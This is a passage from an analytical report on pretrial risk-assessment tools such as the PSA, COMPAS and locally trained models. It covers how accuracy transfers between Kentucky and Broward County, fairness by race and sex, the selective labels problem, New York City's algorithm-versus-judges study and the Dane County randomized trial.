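To see whether the models would work elsewhere, Wang and colleagues trained them on Kentucky data and tested them on Broward County data, then did the reverse. They used only facts recorded in both places, so they dropped age at first offence and juvenile charges, which the Kentucky data lacked. For a fair comparison, they also retrained and tested each model within each place using the same facts. The table shows the AUCs for predicting any new charge within two years.

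| | Kentucky test, trained in Kentucky | Kentucky test, trained in Broward | Broward test, trained in Broward | Broward test, trained in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 0.704 | 0.649 | 0.622 | 0.568 |
| Single decision tree | 0.746 | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.595 |
| Additive stumps | 0.747 | 0.653 | 0.644 | 0.608 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.663 | 0.612 |
| Lasso regression | 0.739 | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
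| Ridge regression | 0.739 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.615 |
| Support vector machine | 0.740 | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.610 |
| Random forest | 0.752 | 0.701 | 0.657 | 0.619 |
| XGBoost | 0.757 | 0.689 | 0.659 | 0.617 |

Every model trained in Broward County did worse in Kentucky than the PSA, which had an AUC of 0.711. These models also did worse than the PSA on violent charges and on both six-month outcomes. Every model trained in Kentucky did worse in Broward County than COMPAS, which had an AUC of 0.631.

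The missing information explains very little of the drop in AUC. Without it, XGBoost's AUC in Kentucky fell only from 0.759 to 0.757. Training on data from Broward County instead of Kentucky lowered it further, to 0.689. For the explainable boosting machine, this change in training data lowered AUC by 0.046, more than the model's lead over the PSA.

The columns differ in the amount of training data as well as in distance. The Broward County models were trained on about 1,560 people and the Kentucky models on about 200,000, so the Broward models might have performed poorly in Kentucky because they were trained on too few cases. The reverse test is better evidence that location matters, because the Kentucky models performed worse in Broward County than the local models did, despite having far more training data.

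The test between Kentucky and Broward County changed how offenses were counted as well as the location. An earlier arrest counted in Kentucky only if it led to a conviction, but in Broward County every earlier arrest counted. A model trained in Kentucky would therefore score a Broward defendant with several dropped charges as if they had several convictions. The definition of recidivism differed in the same way. Two counties that keep similar records might be able to share a model with a much smaller loss in performance.

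Some of the difference seems to come from the people in the two places. In Kentucky, the rate of new convictions peaked among people in their early to mid 30s, while in Broward County the rate of new charges peaked among those aged 18 to 29. Age also appears far less often in the Kentucky RiskSLIM tables than in the Broward ones. Wang and colleagues write that none of the Kentucky tables uses age, but their appendix shows it in the tables for violent and felony charges within two years.

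#### Is the PSA a better traveller?

The PSA was developed partly on cases from Kentucky, so the state was not an entirely new setting for it. In Broward County, the PSA had an AUC of 0.605, and seven of the nine models built for Kentucky scored slightly higher. The largest gap was 0.014, which could easily be chance. For violent charges within two years, the Kentucky models had AUCs from 0.622 to 0.655, and the PSA had 0.649. The PSA, a national points table, therefore predicted about as well in Broward County as the models built for Kentucky.

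These results support the conclusion that models fitted to local records are more accurate than the PSA, which was fitted to national records, but that this advantage disappears when the models are used outside the area they were trained on. They do not establish that learned models are more accurate in general. Isolating the effect of the method would require a learned model trained on the PSA's own development data, which the study did not have.

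### Retraining tools for local use

Wang and colleagues recommend training models where courts will use them and updating them periodically. They tested local training but not periodic updating, because their training and test data came from the same years. A model in use must predict for people who arrive later. They acknowledge that a county may lack the data or the analysts to build its own model, and suggest that states could do the work or that a general model could be adjusted with a small amount of local data.

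In 2017 King County, Washington, paid for its own tool, the Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS), which combines court records with an interview about a defendant's needs. In 2021 the county commissioned Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues to check the tool and refit it to cases from after its introduction. *Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS) Evaluation and Revalidation* compares the refitted version with the PSA and Virginia's pretrial tool, using a sample of 28,147 defendants.

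| AUC | PRINS 2.0 | PSA | Virginia's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Any recidivism | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Violent recidivism | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The leads over the PSA are about as large as in Kentucky. But the new version also used the interview answers, so the comparison does not separate the gain due to local weights. The interviews also take staff time. Staff had assessed only about half of the eligible defendants, which the researchers attributed to limited resources.

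Refitting might also remove factors that do not predict outcomes locally. Severson and colleagues describe an earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that found virtually no correlation between the PSA's age factors and new arrests. The Kentucky models similarly gave youth little weight. The New Mexico study also found that the PSA's overall accuracy had stayed stable since the previous validation, so the case for frequent updates there is weaker than the case for local weights.

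APPR does not let courts change the PSA's factors or points themselves, but RTI plans to adapt the PSA to individual sites with local data and compare each version with the original. That comparison would come much closer than the King County study to isolating the effect of local weights. APPR's project page lists no results yet.

### Race and sex

A model could have a higher overall AUC than another but a lower AUC for one group of defendants. The table gives the two-year AUCs within each group for the three models that Wang and colleagues examined.

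| | PSA, any | Boosting machine, any | RiskSLIM, any | PSA, violent | Boosting machine, violent | RiskSLIM, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.692 | 0.742 | 0.705 | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.744 |
| White | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.708 | 0.740 | 0.770 | 0.736 |
| Other | 0.653 | 0.696 | 0.620 | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.680 |
| Women | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.699 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.706 |
| Men | 0.709 | 0.753 | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.766 | 0.730 |

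The explainable boosting machine improved on the PSA for both Black and white people, and by more for Black people. In predicting any new charge, the improvement was 0.050 for Black people and 0.038 for white people, which reduced the performance gap between the two groups from 0.021 to 0.009.

The "Other" group combines Asian people, people recorded as Indian and everyone else, for a total of 6,240 people, or 2.5 percent of the sample. If they had violent convictions at the average rate, only about 210 reoffended violently, so the figures for this group are much less certain. Every model was worse at predicting any new charge for this group, but the group is so varied that it is hard to infer why.

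RiskSLIM ties with the PSA overall in predicting violence, with AUCs of 0.744 and 0.743, but does worse than the PSA among women and among men. It can still tie overall because its table gives men a point for being male, and ranking men above women raises its overall AUC. The PSA does not use sex. If a court objected to scoring men higher for being men, that point would have to be removed, and RiskSLIM would probably then fall behind.

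#### Calibration

Wang and colleagues checked group calibration and also what they call monotonic calibration, which requires only that the rate of reoffending rise with the score. Neither check shows whether people given a 27 percent risk reoffend at that rate.

When predicting any new charge, the PSA approximately passed both checks at totals below 10 and failed at higher totals. Few people have 12 or 13 points, so the failure may be noise. The scaled score from 1 to 6 puts everyone with 9 or more points in one level. It passed both checks but ranked people slightly less well than the raw total. The failure therefore matters mainly in places like Kentucky that show judges the raw totals. RiskSLIM and the explainable boosting machine passed both checks for race and sex, leaving aside the "Other" group.

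The boosting machine's curves for violence were irregular for both race and sex, so a higher score did not reliably mean a higher rate of violent convictions, and the same score meant different rates in different groups. The article's summary calls the interpretable models fair by these criteria, but it covers only the general outcome. For violence, RiskSLIM roughly met the criteria. The PSA's violent total also met them up to 6 points, although Black people had somewhat higher rates than white people with the same total, and men had higher rates than women. At 7 points the rate fell to zero, probably because very few people had that total.

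So the model that ranked people better by risk of violence had the less trustworthy scores. An agency could recalibrate it by replacing each score with the rate observed among local people who had received that score, and merging neighbouring scores where the rate falls as the score rises. This would correct the overall probabilities, but it would not make the same score mean the same risk for men and women unless the agency converted their scores separately.

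Unlike retraining, recalibration cannot make a tool better at separating reoffenders from others. Pollanen (2026) proves in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves this ability unchanged. At Kentucky's two-year base rate for violence, a tool would have to flag reoffenders at about 28 times the rate of other people for half of its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools flag reoffenders at two to six times the rate of others.

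Retraining does change the order, but the gain in Kentucky was too small to bring flags for violence close to that standard. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if a court flagged the 5 percent of people with the highest scores for violence, about 15 percent of the PSA's flags would be correct, compared with about 18 percent of XGBoost's.

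## What is missed when only released defendants are observed: New York City and Dane County

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe people who were free to reoffend. Before trial, a judge decides which defendants to release, and researchers can't observe how those detained would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

Judges base detention decisions partly on the police account of the arrest and what the lawyers say, and little of that appears in datasets. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same record. If judges detained people at random, or only for reasons in the data, that assumption would be reasonable and the missing outcomes would matter little.

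### One tool, two judges

Suppose a tool gives 500 defendants a low score and 500 a high one. If a judge released everyone, 100 of the low scorers and 250 of the high scorers would be arrested again. Judge A jails 200 of the high scorers after reading worrying police reports, and 140 of them would have been arrested again if released. Judge B instead jails 200 of the low scorers because of threats recorded in the police reports but not in the data, and 70 of them would have been arrested again if released.

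| | Everyone released | Released by Judge A | Released by Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers with a new arrest | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| High scorers with a new arrest | 250 of 500 (50%) | 110 of 300 (37%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The tool looks worse in Judge A's court because the judge has jailed many of the high scorers who would have been arrested again if released. Judge B has jailed many of the low scorers who would have been arrested again, which makes the tool look better in that court. If a county relied on Judge B's figures and released every low scorer, it would expect 50 new arrests among them but get 100.

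This problem affects the local validations of the PSA most directly, because they follow people only while they await trial. It also affects Burgess's parole table, which covered only men the board had chosen to release. The problem is smaller in studies of people leaving prison at the end of a fixed sentence, because nobody selected them for release based on their risk.

Even when two tools are tested on the same released people, the judges' choices may bias the results against one tool more than the other. Kentucky's judges saw the PSA totals but not the scores of the learned models, which did not exist yet. A defendant whom a judge released despite a high PSA total probably had something else in their favour. This would make the PSA look less accurate than it is, and would affect the learned models less. Nobody has measured how much of the gap in Kentucky this explains.

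#### Counting from a later release date

The studies in Broward County and Kentucky followed people imprisoned for the current charge from the time they left prison. This gives those people an outcome, but it measures their behaviour after prison rather than before trial. A man who leaves prison after two years is older, no longer has an open case, and may have lost his home or finished a drug programme. His behaviour is a poor guide to whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him after his arrest.

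If follow-up starts at the charge, it also includes the time that people who never go to prison spend in jail before trial. Someone who spends four of the first six months in jail has only two months in which to reoffend, but counts the same as someone who was free for all six.

### New York City's judges against an algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to work around the missing outcomes. They used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. State law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, so the researchers trained gradient-boosted trees, the method behind XGBoost, to predict failure to appear from each defendant's age, current charge and prior record. They could train the model only on released defendants, roughly three-quarters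 of the total.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with New York City's judges. They ranked defendants by predicted risk and simulated jailing the riskiest until the jail rate matched the judges'. Failures to appear fell by up to 24.7 percent, from about 11.3 to 8.5 for every 100 defendants. The abstract describes this as a reduction in crime, but it counts only missed court appearances. If the algorithm instead kept failures to appear at the judges' level, it could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people. The researchers also report reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and say the same gains are possible while reducing racial disparities.

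The simulation needed outcomes for defendants whom the judges had jailed but the algorithm would release. The researchers assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that the data do not record, as Judge B does, the simulated gain is too large.

#### Strict and lenient judges

Differences between judges provide a check that does not need this assumption. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, if each has 100 cases, a lenient judge might release 90 people, of whom 18 miss a hearing, while a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. The algorithm could then select for jail the ten people it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If five of those ten had missed a hearing, 13 of the remaining 80 did too,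 two fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because everyone counted in it was released.

In tests of this kind, the algorithm was better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional people to jail. But these tests cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail, so the 41.9 percent figure depends more heavily on the filled-in outcomes.

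Judges may also have aims that the algorithm does not account for, such as preventing violence, which can make them look like bad predictors of missed hearings. Ashesh Rambachan later looked for errors that different aims could not explain. He estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges, not with COMPAS or the PSA, so neither result is evidence that boosted trees beat a risk tool. A short points table might have achieved much of the same gain. The simulation also assumes that the court always follows the algorithm, whereas courts that use the PSA give it to a judge as advice.

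### The Dane County trial

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that kind of advice in a randomised trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the clerk's office calculated PSA scores for eligible defendants but gave the court the PSA report only if the case number ended in an even digit. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues call this the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, helped pay for their research.

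The report contained the three PSA scores, the facts they were based on, and a recommendation from the county's decision-making framework, which turns scores into suggested conditions, as a release matrix does. Court commissioners, whom the statistical papers call judges, made the decisions. With or without the report, they had a police affidavit about the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job and family or gave more detail about the defendant's record.

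The analyses focus on the choice between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. Neither choice fully determines whether a defendant is released. Some defendants pay the bail, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

#### What the report changed

The interim data cover 1,891 people and include only each person's first arrest in the study. The table uses Imai and colleagues' counts, with new arrests as the outcome.

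| | Without the PSA report | With the PSA report |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The last row also has the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how the people with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found a way to compare the two columns anyway in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*PNAS*, September 2025). They count a decision as wrong if a person with a signature bond has a new arrest, or if a person with cash bail would have had no new arrest on a signature bond.

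Case numbers split the defendants at random, so about the same share of defendants in each column would have no new arrest if given a signature bond. Some of them got a signature bond and appear in the third row, and the rest got cash bail they did not need. The third row is 0.7 percentage points higher with the report, so unneeded cash bail must be about 0.7 points less common. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest were 1.1 points less common with the report. Together, these two kinds of wrong decision were about 1.7 percentage points less common with the report, which differs from the sum of 0.7 and 1.1 because of rounding.

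A simple margin of error for that difference runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant effect. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the counts above are compatible with either a useful improvement or moderate harm.

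The report did have some effect on the commissioners. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5 percent when they could. Total cash bail hardly changed, because they became stricter with some people and more lenient with others.

Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that, with the report, commissioners became more lenient towards women at all levels of risk and stricter with riskier men. The share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 percent with the report, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72 percent. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

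The method for counting mistakes assumes that the report affects behaviour only through the bail decision. This may not hold, because commissioners could also order monitoring or drug testing, and the framework recommended a supervision level. The method also assumes that a report in one case does not influence the next. A commissioner who saw PSA reports in half the hearings could have learned what the reports usually recommended and applied it in the other half, which would hide some of the effect. Imai and colleagues checked for such spillover and found no sign of it.

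### The PSA's recommendation without a judge

The PSA alone did not decide any defendant's case in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate limits on how well PSA-only decisions would have performed, because their results could differ from those of the commissioner's decisions only in cases where the PSA and the commissioner disagreed.

Among the 943 people without a report, the commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 for whom the PSA's framework recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Suppose 58 of the 195 had a new arrest (an invented number). Following the framework would have meant needless bail for the other 137. The 89 would have received signature bonds, and it is unknown how many of them would have been arrested. Even if none would have been, following the framework would have led to 48 more cases of needless bail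 than the commissioners' decisions did. The total number of mistakes, however, could be anywhere from 10 fewer than the commissioners made to 168 more, depending on how many of the 89 would have been arrested.

The real limits are narrower because the researchers combined both halves of the trial, but the pattern is the same. The PSA alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail, but it might have missed either more or fewer of the people who were later arrested again.

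The comparison then depends on how heavily each error is weighted. The data favour the commissioners if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower weights, including when the two errors count equally, the evidence is inconclusive. The data did not favour the PSA at any weight between 0.01 and 100. The article's statement that PSA-alone decisions are "less accurate than human decisions" is therefore somewhat too strong for new arrests in general.

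The finding holds better for missed hearings and violent arrests. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also covers these outcomes and reports significantly more mistakes by the PSA alone for both.

#### A strict cut-off

Much of this poor result comes from the framework recommending cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the commissioners set it in 25 percent. About 5 percent of people had a new violent arrest, so by that measure at most 5 of every 36 cash bail recommendations could have been right, and at least 31 of every 100 people would have had the wrong recommendation. The commissioners could have been wrong about at most 30, even if every one of their cash bail decisions was a mistake. The PSA would therefore have made more errors than the commissioners however well its scores ranked people.

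The county could change this by recommending cash bail only at higher scores. A comparison that kept the amount of cash bail the same on both sides, as the New York simulation did with the jail rate, would better test the scores themselves.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at when the report is worth showing. The best rule they found shows it only when the violence flag is "yes" and the other two scores are fairly high. Even then, the expected gain is one fewer mistake per 100 cases. They also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It chose cash bail needlessly far more often than the commissioners did. Llama 3 is well behind current models, and it wasn't given the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments.

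### The full trial

Dane County began printing PSA reports for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The trial's two-year follow-up was far from over, so the decision could not have been based on the final results.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published those results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with an NCA score of 5, for example, the report reduced the share given signature bonds from 58 to 45 percent and raised the share given cash bail of up to $500 from 19 to 30 percent. But defendants had a new arrest in 28 percent of cases with the report and 27 percent without it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent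 arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

The interim data covered about 40 percent of the trial's cases, which implies a total of roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the one-point difference in new arrests has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations, one of which is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the FTA score. That rate covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so the score may look less informative than it was, as in Judge A's court.

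Their other explanation is that the bail decision rarely changes what defendants do. They estimate that it would affect the behavior of only about 5 percent. The rest would either come to court and stay out of trouble, or fail to do so, whatever the commissioner decided. The lab is running trials of the PSA in other jurisdictions and plans to check whether both explanations hold there.

#### Better rankings and the same decisions

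If the estimate of 5 percent is roughly right, a more accurate score would not have helped much. Suppose a county replaces the PSA with a model whose AUC is higher by as much as that of the best models in Kentucky, and the new scores lead commissioners to switch 50 of every 1,000 defendants from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5 percent of those 50 respond to bail, the county prevents two or three failures for every 1,000 defendants.

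The county could do better with a model that identified the people whom bail would influence, but AUC does not measure that. Giving a high score to a man who will be rearrested if released, with or without bail, raises a model's AUC, but setting bail for him prevents the arrest only if he cannot pay it. AUC also rises when a model correctly orders two low-risk people, even if both would get a signature bond anyway. Some of the information a better model adds may already be in the police affidavit that the commissioner has.

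Unlike bail, jail makes it impossible for a defendant to skip a hearing. The New York simulation counts every missed hearing as prevented if the defendant is jailed, which helps explain why its gains are so much larger than any in Dane County.
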